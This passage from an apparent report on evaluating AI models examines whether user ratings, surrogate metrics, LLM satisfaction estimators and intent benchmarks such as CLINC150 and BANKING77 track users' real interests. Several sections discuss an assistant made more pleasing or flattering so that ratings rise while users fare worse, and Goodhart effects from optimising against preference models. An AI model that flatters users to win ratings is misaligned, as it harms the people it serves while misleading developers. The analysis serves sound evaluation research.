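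The formula can also estimate, within limits, what an observed correlation would be without measurement noise. If half the variation in de Haan and colleagues' satisfaction scores were noise and their record of who stayed were perfect, correcting for the noise would raise their correlation from 0.184 to 0.26, which is still weak.

Both calculations assume that the errors are random and unrelated to each other. Jacobs and Wallach mention heights on dating websites, which men exaggerate more often than women and by more. Averaging a million profiles would not remove that error. Flattery can bias ratings in the same way if it raises them all. Related errors can also inflate a correlation. For example, a cheerful person may give five stars today and report no regrets in three months, whatever the assistant did for her.

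### A correlation that misleads

A score can correlate positively with users' interests and still lead a developer to the wrong decision. The invented figures below show how.

Each conversation has a benefit B, meaning how much it helps the user, and a pleasingness P, meaning how agreeable it is. The two are independent and each has a variance of 1. Users' ratings reward both, with random noise of variance 2:

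R = B + P + noise

Pleasingness does some harm, perhaps because agreeable replies leave mistakes uncorrected, so the user's interest is:

V = B − 0.5P

The ratings have a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and V has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Their covariance, the raw measure of how far they move together, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so their correlation is 0.5 ÷ √(4 × 1.25), or about +0.22. This is slightly higher than de Haan and colleagues' figure for customer retention. An analyst with a million logged conversations would find the correlation highly statistically significant and might well declare the rating valid.

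The company then releases an update that raises P by 1 in every conversation and does not change B. The average rating goes up by 1, but the average user is worse off by 0.5.

The analyst's arithmetic was correct. Highly rated conversations are better on average, because high ratings come from benefit as often as from pleasingness, and benefit does more good than pleasingness does harm. The update, however, changed only pleasingness. A correlation across conversations is evidence about which conversations went well, but a developer choosing between versions needs to know whether the changes that raise ratings also leave users better off. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model has the same structure, with session length in place of ratings.

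The right comparison is therefore across updates. If changes in B and P from one update to the next are independent, then:

Covariance of the changes in R and V = (variance of changes in B) − 0.5 × (variance of changes in P)

This is positive as long as changes in pleasingness vary less than twice as much as changes in benefit. A company could rely on its ratings if its updates mostly fix errors, but not if they mostly adjust the assistant's manner.

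The score itself can also shift the balance. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. If a team's bonus depends on R, and charm is easier to add than competence, the next updates will mostly raise P. Jacobs and Wallach report that scoring teachers by pupils' results encouraged them to teach to the test. Developers face a similar problem when they train a model too hard against a preference model.

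### Surrogates in medicine and online experiments

Medical researchers have long had to choose treatments before the outcome they care about arrives. A cancer trial may use tumour size in place of survival, and AIDS researchers have used counts of CD4 white blood cells. Such a stand-in is a surrogate endpoint. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for one in 1989, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write as:

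W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment, Y the long-term outcome, S the surrogate and X whatever the researchers knew about each person beforehand. The formula means that once S and X are known, W provides no further information about Y. Among otherwise similar patients with tumours of the same size, those who took the drug should survive just as long as those who did not.

For an assistant, the Prentice criterion requires that two similar users who give the same rating fare equally well, whichever version they used. The invented ratings fail this criterion badly. If all the quantities are normally distributed, users of the more pleasing version are on average 0.625 worse off than users of the old version who gave the same rating.

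A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index. The researcher first fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures, using historical records that include both. She then runs a short experiment, uses the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome, and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

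Applied to the invented example, an index that uses ratings alone gets the harmful update wrong. One that also includes a separate measure of pleasingness, such as annotators' marks for flattery, gets the direction right both times:

| Update | Change in average rating | Prediction from ratings alone | Prediction from ratings and pleasingness | True change in the user's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
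| Raises benefit by 1 | +1 | +0.125 | +0.33 | +1 |
| Raises pleasingness by 1 | +1 | +0.125 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The measured gain from the good update is still too small because noise in the ratings hides part of the benefit. Athey and colleagues illustrate the same advantage with advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well while advertisements are informative, then fail to predict them once someone introduces clickbait. Adding time spent on the website as a second measure would probably reduce the error.

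The method rests on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: chance decides who gets the treatment, or the researchers can adjust for whatever else did. It fails if keen users choose the new version for themselves.
- Surrogacy: the Prentice criterion holds for the short-term measures taken together. It fails if the treatment also works through a route that nobody recorded. Smaller classes, for example, may raise later earnings through social skills that exam marks miss.
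- Comparability: people with the same short-term measures and the same background have the same long-term prospects in the historical records and in the experiment. It may fail if the records come from a different kind of user or a much older assistant.

Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden factor affects both the short-term score and the long-term outcome. People with a lot of free time may use a service heavily this week and still be using it next year, without the heavy use causing them to stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can lead to a change that raises the score but worsens the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a change might greatly increase use among loyal subscribers, who were never going to leave, and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling,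 so that total engagement rises while retention falls.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and tried to recover them using records from three other sites. Their estimates, based on six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, came close to the programme's actual effects over nine years. For average employment, the estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, was 35% smaller than with the direct method. The index worked well here, but early employment is unusually closely related to later employment. Athey and colleagues could also check their answer only because the long-term results existed. When no dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome, the three assumptions together have no testable consequences.

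### Learning from many past A/B tests

Large online companies have another option because they run thousands of A/B tests and follow some for months. They can compare past product updates, as the invented example required, to see which short-term measures moved in line with the long-term outcome.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a method of this kind and tried it on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy metric as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

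Proxy quality = (correlation between the true effects) ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the proxy's true effects)

The denominator again represents attenuation, and it shrinks as an experiment gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the experiment's size. In a small experiment, a steady measure that is loosely related to the outcome may be better, while a large one can use a noisy measure that follows the outcome closely.

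The method assumes that the next experiment resembles the previous ones, though it doesn't require the Prentice criterion. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption that won't suit every application, but they found no significant evidence against it in their own data. A company that has just replaced its scripted chatbot with a language model would have much less reason to accept it.

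In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with measured effects after 63 days in 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, and the early predictions never favoured a change that proved significantly harmful. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so much of the agreement concerned changes with no detectable effect. The early predictions identified 65% of the changes that merited launch based on the 63-day results. Both measurements also tracked the same quantity, and the 63 days included the first 14. The study is good evidence that two weeks of data on a measure can predict effects on that same measure at two months, but it does not show that satisfaction predicts welfare.

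Industry experience is similarly reassuring, with exceptions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop of 26 experts, most from online platforms, who thought that short-term gains rarely became long-term losses, or the reverse. Reversals were more common when a change affected content quality, revenue from users or prices. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's level after three months. In a Bing experiment, deliberately worse search results made people work harder at first and return less later. Changing an assistant's advice seems closer to these cases than to changing a button's colour, since the quality of advice may take time to show.

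The workshop's participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary records, but they also described several ways for experiments to mislead:

- Chance fluctuations can push a short-term measure and the long-term outcome up together in the same test. Analysts who shuffle users into fake treatment groups still find strong relationships between the two, although nothing happened to anyone.
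- Companies stop obviously bad changes early, so their long experiments contain few serious failures to learn from.
- Short tests include too many heavy users and can miss people who seldom visit.
- A permanent change goes on affecting people after the test has ended, which breaks the surrogacy assumption. A new assistant model is a change of this kind.

One participant gave an example that fits Goodhart's law. A team finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and starts sending every user a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises but no longer predicts day-60 engagement. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, although a few such experiments may be enough to check whether a surrogate works.

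Most of the long-term outcomes in this industry research are retention, revenue or use. The same statistical methods would work equally well for regret, debt or health, but somebody would have to record those outcomes in at least some randomised experiments.

### Reading a validation study

Four questions help to establish how much a study says about users' interests:

- What was the criterion? Correct answers, money saved and later regret are each closer to some account of the user's interest than retention or revenue is. A second satisfaction question is hardly an independent check.
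- When did the researchers measure it? Anderson and colleagues argue that tests confined to one session miss harms that build up gradually, such as entrenched beliefs and over-reliance.
- Who supplied the judgement? It may come from the user, an annotator, a language model or an official record. If the same person supplied both the score and the criterion, a shared mood or misunderstanding could account for part of the correlation.
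- Did the researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the system? If they only compared conversations in a log, they may have shown that well-rated chats tend to go well, but not that a change which raises ratings will help anyone.

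## Surveys, annotators and automatic estimates of satisfaction

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant. Thirty of them press a thumbs button, and 24 of those press thumbs-up, so 80% of the ratings are positive. From these ratings alone, the share of all users who were satisfied could be anywhere from 2.4%, if the 970 who pressed nothing were all dissatisfied, to 99.4%, if they were all satisfied.

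More generally, if a share r of users respond and a share p of those responses are positive:

r × p ≤ share of all users who were satisfied ≤ r × p + (1 − r)

The distance between the two limits is 1 − r, the share of users who didn't respond. A higher response rate narrows the range, but having more users at the same rate doesn't. With 24,000 thumbs-up among 30,000 responses from a million users, the range is the same. If half the users had responded and 80% of them had been positive, the range would run from 40% to 90%.

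Anyone who quotes 80% as the share of satisfied users is therefore assuming that satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to respond. When they aren't, the correction is:

True odds of satisfaction = observed odds × (dissatisfied users' response rate ÷ satisfied users' response rate)

If 80% of ratings are positive, the observed odds are 4 to 1. If satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied users to press a rating button, the true odds are 2 to 1, so 67% of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to press one, the true odds are 8 to 1, so 89% were satisfied.

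Comparing two versions of an assistant avoids this problem only if the new version doesn't change people's habits of responding. If a warmer manner makes satisfied users one and a half times as likely to press the button, positivity rises from 80% to 86% even though no more users are satisfied.

### Buttons and typed complaints

How users choose to respond can also affect the result. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with typed thanks and complaints, which they found using two classifiers, in the same week of Bing Copilot conversations. More of the positive feedback came through the buttons, and more of the negative feedback came through typed messages. Annoyed users may prefer to type because they still want a better answer, while satisfied users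 can press a button and leave. Whatever the reason, a company that reported only the share of thumbs that were positive would leave out many complaints. The comparison is rough because the classifiers learned from GPT-4's labels and looked for only two patterns.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT also lean positive. The company sampled one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and kept the replies that users had both rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down and followed with another message. Of the roughly 60,000 replies that remained, 86% were rated thumbs-up. The sample excludes users who pressed thumbs-down and left without sending another message.

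### Success minus effort

Researchers have tried for decades to estimate satisfaction without asking every user. An early and influential method is PARADISE, which Marilyn Walker and colleagues proposed in 1997 for spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service that gives train times. It scores a conversation by how well the system completed the task, minus what the conversation cost the user:

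Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, measured as the chance-corrected agreement between the information exchanged and the information the task required. Each cᵢ measures something that counts against the system, such as the number of turns or the number of times the user had to repeat herself. N rescales every measure to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that turns and seconds can go into the same sum. The weights α and wᵢ set how much each measure contributes.

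Researchers find the weights by giving people set tasks, asking them afterwards how satisfied they were, and using linear regression to find the weights that best predict the answers. The formula can then score new conversations without a survey. If α were 0.5 and the only cost, number of turns, had a weight of 0.3, a call with task success one standard deviation above average and number of turns two standard deviations above average would score 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

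PARADISE records task success separately from satisfaction, so α, the weight its regression gives to success, can help reveal problems with the ratings. If many customers asked to cancel, failed to cancel and still gave five stars, α would be small or even negative. That would be a reason to doubt the ratings. But because the regression is fitted to predict satisfaction, the resulting formula would score service as if success mattered little or even made it worse.

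One measure in Bernard and Balog (2025), *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, similarly balances reward and cost by dividing the number of recommendations a user accepts by the number of turns in the conversation. They analysed 467 conversations between users and nine film-recommending chatbots. After the conversations, users said whether they were satisfied or frustrated. Bernard and Balog compared rankings of the chatbots using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The ranking by accepted recommendations per turn had a τ of 0.78 with the ranking by user satisfaction, so 32 of the 36 pairs of chatbots were in the same order. The ranking by the share of conversations with any accepted recommendation had a τ of 0.67 with the satisfaction ranking.

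The τ between satisfaction and Recall@1, a standard laboratory measure, was far lower, at 0.07. Recall@1 checks whether a chatbot's top suggestion matches the film recorded in an existing dialogue. Bernard and Balog point out that a user usually wants something that suits her tastes, rather than one particular film.

Nine chatbots is a small sample, and even the best satisfied only about half its users. The criterion was also another opinion from the same conversation. Nobody checked whether people watched the films or liked them. The cancellation chat from the video service would score very well on accepted recommendations per turn, since the customer took only a few messages to accept the one offer she was made.

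### When someone else does the rating

Many researchers have no access to users, so they pay annotators to read conversations and judge how satisfied the user was. *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two widely used collections of such conversations, MultiWOZ and SGD, in which people do things like book hotels and restaurants. Annotators gave 11,141 of 12,553 MultiWOZ samples a 3 on a five-point scale. Abolghasemi and colleagues count a 3 as satisfied because they want to find conversations that went wrong. By that rule, 94% of the ratings count as satisfied, compared with 5% under the usual CSAT formula, which counts only 4s and 5s.

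Annotators also differ in what they value. In a 2022 study of ratings of film-recommendation dialogues, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke found that some annotators cared mainly whether a reply was relevant, while others were content if it was interesting.

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much differences between annotators matter. Professional annotators, three per conversation, read 250 artificial conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. They rated overall satisfaction from 1 to 4 and answered eight more specific questions about qualities such as naturalness, sources and conciseness. The researchers' predictions of an annotator's overall rating had a correlation of 0.61 with her actual rating when they used her own answers to the specific questions, but only 0.36 when they used other annotators' answers about the same conversation and did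 not adjust for her habits. If annotators' answers predict each other's satisfaction ratings this poorly, they are unlikely to predict the satisfaction of the user in the conversation much better.

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it built a classifier to judge the quality of ChatGPT conversations. The classifier uses GPT-5 to read the user's next message and mark the exchange Good, Bad or Unknown. When human annotators labeled 149 messages from a public collection in the same way, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (an average kappa of 0.20). The classifier's kappa with the annotators' most common answer was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.27. The annotators didn't see the assistant's replies, which OpenAI considered too long and sometimes too technical for them to assess.

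OpenAI also compared the classifier with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using the 60,000 rated replies. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message Good as Bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely, so the classifier did little better than chance for users who had just reported that they were unhappy.

OpenAI applied the classifier to about 1.1 million conversations and found Good exchanges roughly three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Shi and colleagues, who also searched ChatGPT users' follow-up messages, had found over twice as many conversations with signs of dissatisfaction as with signs of satisfaction. The samples and definitions differ, but such a large gap suggests that the results depend heavily on what researchers count as a sign of satisfaction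 or dissatisfaction.

The classifier's ratio of Good to Bad was over 7 for personal conversation and role play, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Users may have been happier with the personal conversations. They may also write more warmly in them, whereas a programmer whose code now runs may move on without saying so. A rise in the overall ratio could then come partly from a change in what people talk about.

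Outside raters may know more than users about the subject of a conversation. A doctor who reads an assistant's medical advice, for example, may notice a dangerous mistake in an answer that pleased the patient. But in the studies described here, annotators mostly guessed how the user felt or judged how the conversation read, so researchers made little use of such expertise.

### Learning a rubric from users' thumbs

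Lin and colleagues' method, called SPUR, learns from ratings that users gave themselves. It has three steps:

1. Extract reasons. GPT-4 receives a conversation along with the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. Distil a rubric. GPT-4 reads the reasons in batches and condenses them into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. It carries the draft list into the next batch and revises it until the reasons run out.
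3. Score new conversations. GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 signs is present. A sign that is absent gets 0, and one that is present gets 1 to 10 for how much it probably affected the user's overall satisfaction.

The final score is a subtraction:

Satisfaction score = (sum of the ten satisfaction items) − (sum of the ten dissatisfaction items)

For Bing Copilot, signs of satisfaction included gratitude, follow-up questions and accepting a suggestion. Signs of dissatisfaction included repetition, errors and a sudden end to the conversation. All 20 signs were significantly related to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

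After learning from about 400 rated Copilot conversations, SPUR predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings correctly 77.2% of the time. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was 75.4 out of 100. GPT-4 without a rubric was correct 73.7% of the time, and a simple statistical model based on numerical summaries of the text was correct 72.5% of the time. The improvement is modest, and SPUR's main benefit is that a developer can see which signs lowered a score and look for the cause.

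A rubric doesn't transfer well between products. Lin and colleagues applied the Copilot rubric to three collections of booking and recommendation dialogues, and rubrics learned from those collections scored 13% higher on F1 on average. The booking rubric included signs that don't apply to a general assistant, such as a failed reservation or a false confirmation.

Lin and colleagues also tested a publicly available preference model of the kind developers use in training. It correctly predicted whether Copilot users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down only 52.0% of the time. They suggest this is because such models learn from the judgments of people other than the user in the conversation. A preference model and a satisfaction estimator can therefore disagree about the same reply even when each accurately measures what it was designed to measure.

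SPUR's rubric was derived from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it can contain only what distinguishes conversations that users liked. In the cancellation chat, the video customer thanked the assistant, accepted its suggestion and expressed no frustration. If GPT-4 gave those items 8, 7 and 6, the chat would score +21, with nothing to subtract. *Who's in Charge?* found more thumbs-up ratings than usual on conversations flagged for possible disempowerment, and an estimator trained on those ratings would tend to learn the same preference.

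### Estimators that miss unhappy users

A simpler method is to skip the rubric and ask a language model how satisfied the user was. Hashemi and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In their main test, 13 of the professional annotators held 223 conversations about Azure with live assistants and rated their own experience from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5's most likely answer had a root-mean-square error of 1.19 points on that scale, and an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability it gave each one, had an error of 0.90. Both did worse than always guessing the average rating in the training data, which had an error of 0.82.

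The researchers' own method asks the model all nine questions separately. A small neural network then learns how the model's answers relate to each annotator's ratings, including how strict that annotator is. The error fell to 0.42, but the correlation with actual ratings was only 0.35. These results are hard to reconcile, because an error that small would require a correlation of well over 0.8 if both were calculated on the same pooled ratings. Most of the improvement may have come from learning which annotators give high marks rather than which conversations deserved them. When the researchers removed the adjustment for individual annotators, the error went back up to 0.60 and the correlation fell to 0.20.

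The specific questions also hint at what drives ratings. Removing the question about whether the assistant cited sources cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, and removing the one about efficiency cut it to 0.16. Removing the question about redundancy made almost no difference. An automatic estimate of the share of factually correct sentences correlated only 0.22 with satisfaction. The annotators were acting as users, and someone whose own server had stopped working might have cared less about citations and more about whether the fix worked.

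A different weakness appears when most of the training examples come from satisfied users. Abolghasemi and colleagues took 851 test samples from MultiWOZ, of which annotators had labelled 811 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied. They had GPT-4 rewrite the last reply in each dialogue to reverse the user's satisfaction, for instance by ignoring the user's request. Annotators then read the rewrites, and the researchers kept the 543 that had reversed the label. Of these, 524 were now dissatisfied and 19 satisfied.

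An estimator built on BERT, an older language model, correctly classified 95.3% of the original dialogues but only 3.5% of the rewritten ones. Labeling every dialogue "satisfied" would give the same scores (811 ÷ 851 and 19 ÷ 543). A more elaborate estimator, ASAP, fell from 94.9% to 4.2%. A company that tested only on the original dialogues would think its estimator was excellent, even though it almost never detected dissatisfaction.

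Two small language models, Zephyr and Mistral, did much better on the rewritten dialogues after seeing two labelled examples, with accuracies of 89.0% and 82.3%. But the failures in GPT-4's rewrites may be unusually obvious. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that Zephyr identified 465 of the 524 dissatisfied dialogues among the rewrites but only 15 of the 40 among the originals. Mistral identified 12 of those 40. Rewriting dialogues is a good way to expose an estimator that always gives the same answer, but success on the rewrites doesn't show that an estimator will recognise ordinary dissatisfaction.

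The criterion here was the label annotators assigned before seeing how the user responded. Their instructions defined dissatisfaction as the system failing to understand or fulfil the request. That is closer to task success than to a feeling, which probably helps explain why their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.84 on the MultiWOZ rewrites). An annotator applying this definition might well mark the cancellation chat as dissatisfied, because the customer asked to cancel and is still subscribed.

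### Satisfaction with AI search summaries

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines users' own ratings with a record of what they did. It examines the AI overviews that search engines place above ordinary results. In a laboratory, 31 people rated the overviews for 554 searches from 1 to 5. Another 6,589 ratings came from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who answered a pop-up question beneath the overview. People who ignored the pop-up are missing from this second group.

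In ordinary search, reading a page for more than 30 seconds usually counts as a good sign. When the results include an AI overview, it could mean that the overview failed to answer the question, or that it answered so well that the user wanted to know more. Wang and colleagues' estimator therefore gives a language model the question, the overview and the page the user visited. The model labels each action separately as positive, negative or neutral before predicting the rating.

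In the laboratory study, DeepSeek-V3.2 was used without further training, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with users' ratings. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model trained for the commercial data, reached 0.46, but its predictions were still off by an average of 1.08 points on the five-point scale. Some of that error is noise in the ratings. If the ratings' reliability were 0.5, the correlation of 0.46 would be about 0.65 without that noise.

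Behaviour added information. When the researchers withheld it from DeepSeek-V3.2, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory and from 0.41 to 0.35 on the commercial data.

Wang and colleagues also compared the ratings with automatic scores for the quality of the overview. On the commercial data, scores for the answer's relevance to the question correlated with satisfaction at 0.23 to 0.32, while scores for faithfulness (whether the overview's sources supported its claims) correlated at 0.03 to 0.08. Automatic faithfulness scores are imperfect, and noise in them would lower the correlation. But the result also makes sense, because people who have to look something up can usually tell whether an answer addresses their question but often can't tell whether it is true.

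That weak connection matters because Wang and colleagues propose, as future work, using predicted satisfaction directly as a reward for training AI overviews. On most accounts of users' interests, someone who searches for a drug dose needs the correct number, and training on a rating that barely responds to faithfulness would do little to make a model give it.

### Ratings checked against other ratings

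The estimators in these studies predict ratings by users or annotators, so accurate predictions are at most evidence of convergent validity. Jiang and colleagues' Cortana study went slightly further by also checking satisfaction against interest in the product, though not against any benefit to users.

A developer might hope that the links form a chain, so that if an estimator tracks ratings and ratings track users' interests, the estimator tracks interests too. With imperfect correlations, this doesn't follow. If a is the correlation between estimator and rating, and b is the correlation between rating and interest, the correlation between estimator and interest can lie anywhere in this range:

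a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

If a is 0.46, the best result for AI overviews, and b is 0.6, a generous assumption, the estimator's correlation with users' interests could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.99. The formula guarantees a positive correlation only when a² + b² is greater than 1. With a at 0.46, the correlation between ratings and users' interests would have to be at least 0.89, and none of these studies measured it.

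The extremes of that range are unlikely in practice, and an estimator can be useful without that guarantee. If it reliably finds users who repeat themselves, complain or point out errors, a company can fix the underlying problems, and most of the fixes will be good for users. The risk is in failures that users don't notice during the conversation, because these won't show up in the rating or in an estimate of it.

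The rewriting method in *CAUSE* could test for this directly. A researcher could write a second version of the cancellation chat in which the assistant ends the subscription, keeping the same friendly tone and the same "thanks" from the customer. Annotators who had her viewing record and the later charges could confirm which version left her better off. If an estimator gave both versions the same score, that score would reflect the customer's politeness rather than her interests.

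## Tests of whether systems recognise what users want

Intent tests look more objective than satisfaction ratings because a customer's good mood can raise her rating but doesn't affect whether the software identifies her intent correctly. To build a test, the developer writes a fixed list of intents, gathers example messages for each, and has people label every message with one intent. The developer then trains a classifier on most of the messages and measures its accuracy on the rest.

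### Two standard tests

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, introduced a test now known as CLINC150, after Clinc, the company where they worked. It contains 22,500 messages covering 150 intents, from transferring money to asking whether rice is safe after three days in the fridge. Each intent has 100 messages for training, 20 for tuning and 30 for the final test. Another 1,200 messages, such as "how are my sports teams doing", are out of scope, meaning they match none of the 150 intents. A good system should recognise these and reply that it can't help.

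BERT did best on the in-scope test messages, labelling 96.9% of them correctly, but it recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope messages, which fitted none of the 150 labels. It gave the rest one of those labels anyway, so a real assistant would have responded to a request the user had not made. When the researchers raised the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250, BERT recognised 59.2% of the out-of-scope test messages, and the best system, Rasa, recognised 66.0%. BERT's original results still combine to an overall accuracy of 86.6%, despite the missed out-of-scope messages, because 4,500 of the 5,500 test messages were in scope.

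BANKING77 covers a single field in more detail. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, collected 13,083 customer-service messages covering 77 banking intents, some of which overlap. A version of BERT trained on the full training set correctly identified the intent of 93.66% of the test messages. Researchers still use both collections. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), for example, evaluates a new classifier on them.

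The labels used to score intent recognition may be wrong. *Label Errors in BANKING77* (Ying and Thomas, 2022) describes a check of one dataset's labels, prompted by a classifier that did badly on several intents. The check looked for messages whose labels were improbable under a statistical model, and for pairs of very similar messages with different labels. The two methods flagged 1,428 of the 10,003 training messages, or 14%. Three customers asked how long a new card would take, and their messages were labelled "card arrival", "card delivery estimate" and "contactless not working".

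Ying and Thomas did not check the flagged messages by hand, so some of the labels may be correct. When they removed all of these messages, their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. That doesn't prove the labels were wrong, because one of their methods flagged messages that were difficult for a similar classifier. They examined only the training messages, but if 14% of the test labels were wrong too, a system that identified every customer's intent correctly would score about 86%, and a classifier could reach 93.66% only by learning to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

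### When average accuracy hides a costly failure

Even when every test message is labelled correctly, average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000 messages, ten of which report fraud. Misfiling a fraud report costs the customer £400 on average, because the thief keeps spending, while misfiling any other message wastes £1 worth of the customer's time.

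| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud reports labelled correctly | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other messages labelled correctly | 970 of 990 | 940 of 990 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Cost of the errors to customers | £3,220 | £450 |

System A is more accurate, but its mistakes cost customers seven times as much.

Many researchers report F1, which combines two figures for each intent. Recall is the share of fraud reports that the system finds, and precision is the share of its fraud labels that are correct:

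F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If System A labels four messages as fraud and two of them are fraud, its precision is 50%, its recall is 20% and its F1 for fraud is 0.29. These scores reveal the failure only if somebody looks at fraud separately. If the bank has 77 intents and the other 76 each have an F1 of 0.98, the average F1 is still 0.97. A bank that wanted to protect its customers would report recall for each intent where errors are especially harmful, and weight errors by the harm they do.

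### The request, the goal and the need

Suppose another customer types "How do I raise my transfer limit?" She is asking for instructions, but her goal may be to send £8,000 to a new account this afternoon. If a man claiming to work for the bank's fraud team has told her to move her savings there, she needs someone to stop her. A classifier that chooses "transfer limit" is scored as correct whether or not it detects her goal or the danger.

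The literal request, the goal and the need correspond roughly to what Gabriel calls instructions, intentions and interest, and each needs a different check. Anyone who reads the message can say what it literally asks for. The customer is the best person to confirm her goal. Her need depends on facts she may not know, such as who owns the receiving account.

CLINC150 mostly tests whether software recognises the literal request. Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write messages for particular intents. If a message matched none of the 150 intents, the researchers moved it to the out-of-scope set, so they labelled a message by its wording when that differed from the writer's purpose. This is reasonable for a test of how well software interprets wording, but a high score is not evidence that the software understands purposes people express badly.

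BANKING77 sometimes requires a little more inference. If a customer writes that she has found her lost card and asks whether she can still use it, the correct label is "link to existing card", not "card lost". The classifier has to infer her purpose, but only by choosing from a predefined list.

### Who writes the list of intents

Providers usually write the list of intents themselves. For CLINC150, crowd workers wrote things they might ask an assistant, and Clinc's researchers then grouped these messages into intents by hand. "Create a contact labeled mom" is a sensible thing to ask an assistant, and it counts as out of scope only because the list has no intent for it. A company that didn't want its assistant to handle cancellations could leave "cancel subscription" off the list. If its test then included only messages that matched a listed intent, it could report 99% accuracy without testing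 whether the assistant understood a customer who wanted to cancel.

Language models can now draft such a list from conversation logs. TnT-LLM, a method from 2024, has a model summarise a sample of documents, propose categories based on one batch, and then add, split or merge categories as it reads more batches. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, replace this fixed sequence with a coordinating model that decides which of several specialised agents to use next. A typical run goes like this:

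1. Six or seven "proposers" read random samples of messages and draft their own lists, some with fine distinctions and others with broad groups.
2. A "synthesizer" merges the drafts after reading some of the messages behind them. It marks any category that only one proposer found as less certain.
3. An "auditor" tries to place messages that no agent has read. It rates its confidence in each placement from 1 to 5, or answers "none" if nothing fits.
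4. A "critic" looks for overlaps, gaps and vague boundaries, and an "investigator" searches the messages to settle particular doubts.
5. The coordinator stops when the critic has no serious objections, more than 85% of the audited messages have a category, and average confidence is at least 4 in every category. It can also stop when the last two or three steps have brought no improvement.

Another model then labels every message using only the category names and descriptions. On seven public collections, including CLINC150 and BANKING77, Löwe and Silcock's groupings matched the human labels 47% better than the strongest earlier method, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The comparison depends on the quality of the human labels, including the disputed ones in BANKING77.

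Drafting the list from logs can reveal purposes the provider never thought of, but the provider still has a lot of control. Löwe and Silcock let whoever runs the system give an instruction about what the categories are for, such as "focus on actionable categories for a support team". The critic treats it as a serious fault if the categories are coherent but don't suit that use. A support team might not find "customers who regret subscribing" actionable. The logs also leave out anything customers have learned not to ask the assistant.

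Developers can validate a set of intent categories partly by measuring coverage, the share of messages that fit one of the categories. At 85% coverage, 150,000 out of a million messages would fit none, and these could easily include a rare intent that is harmful to miss. Developers should read a sample of these messages before treating them as noise.

Agreement between annotators is a second check. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 378 conversations about programming from two public logs. Four experts sorted 80 of them by hand and identified 11 intents behind users' instructions, such as fixing bugs, adding a feature and questioning the model's answer. The experts applied the categories fairly consistently, with an average kappa of at least 0.78, but experts can agree about a user's purpose and still be wrong.

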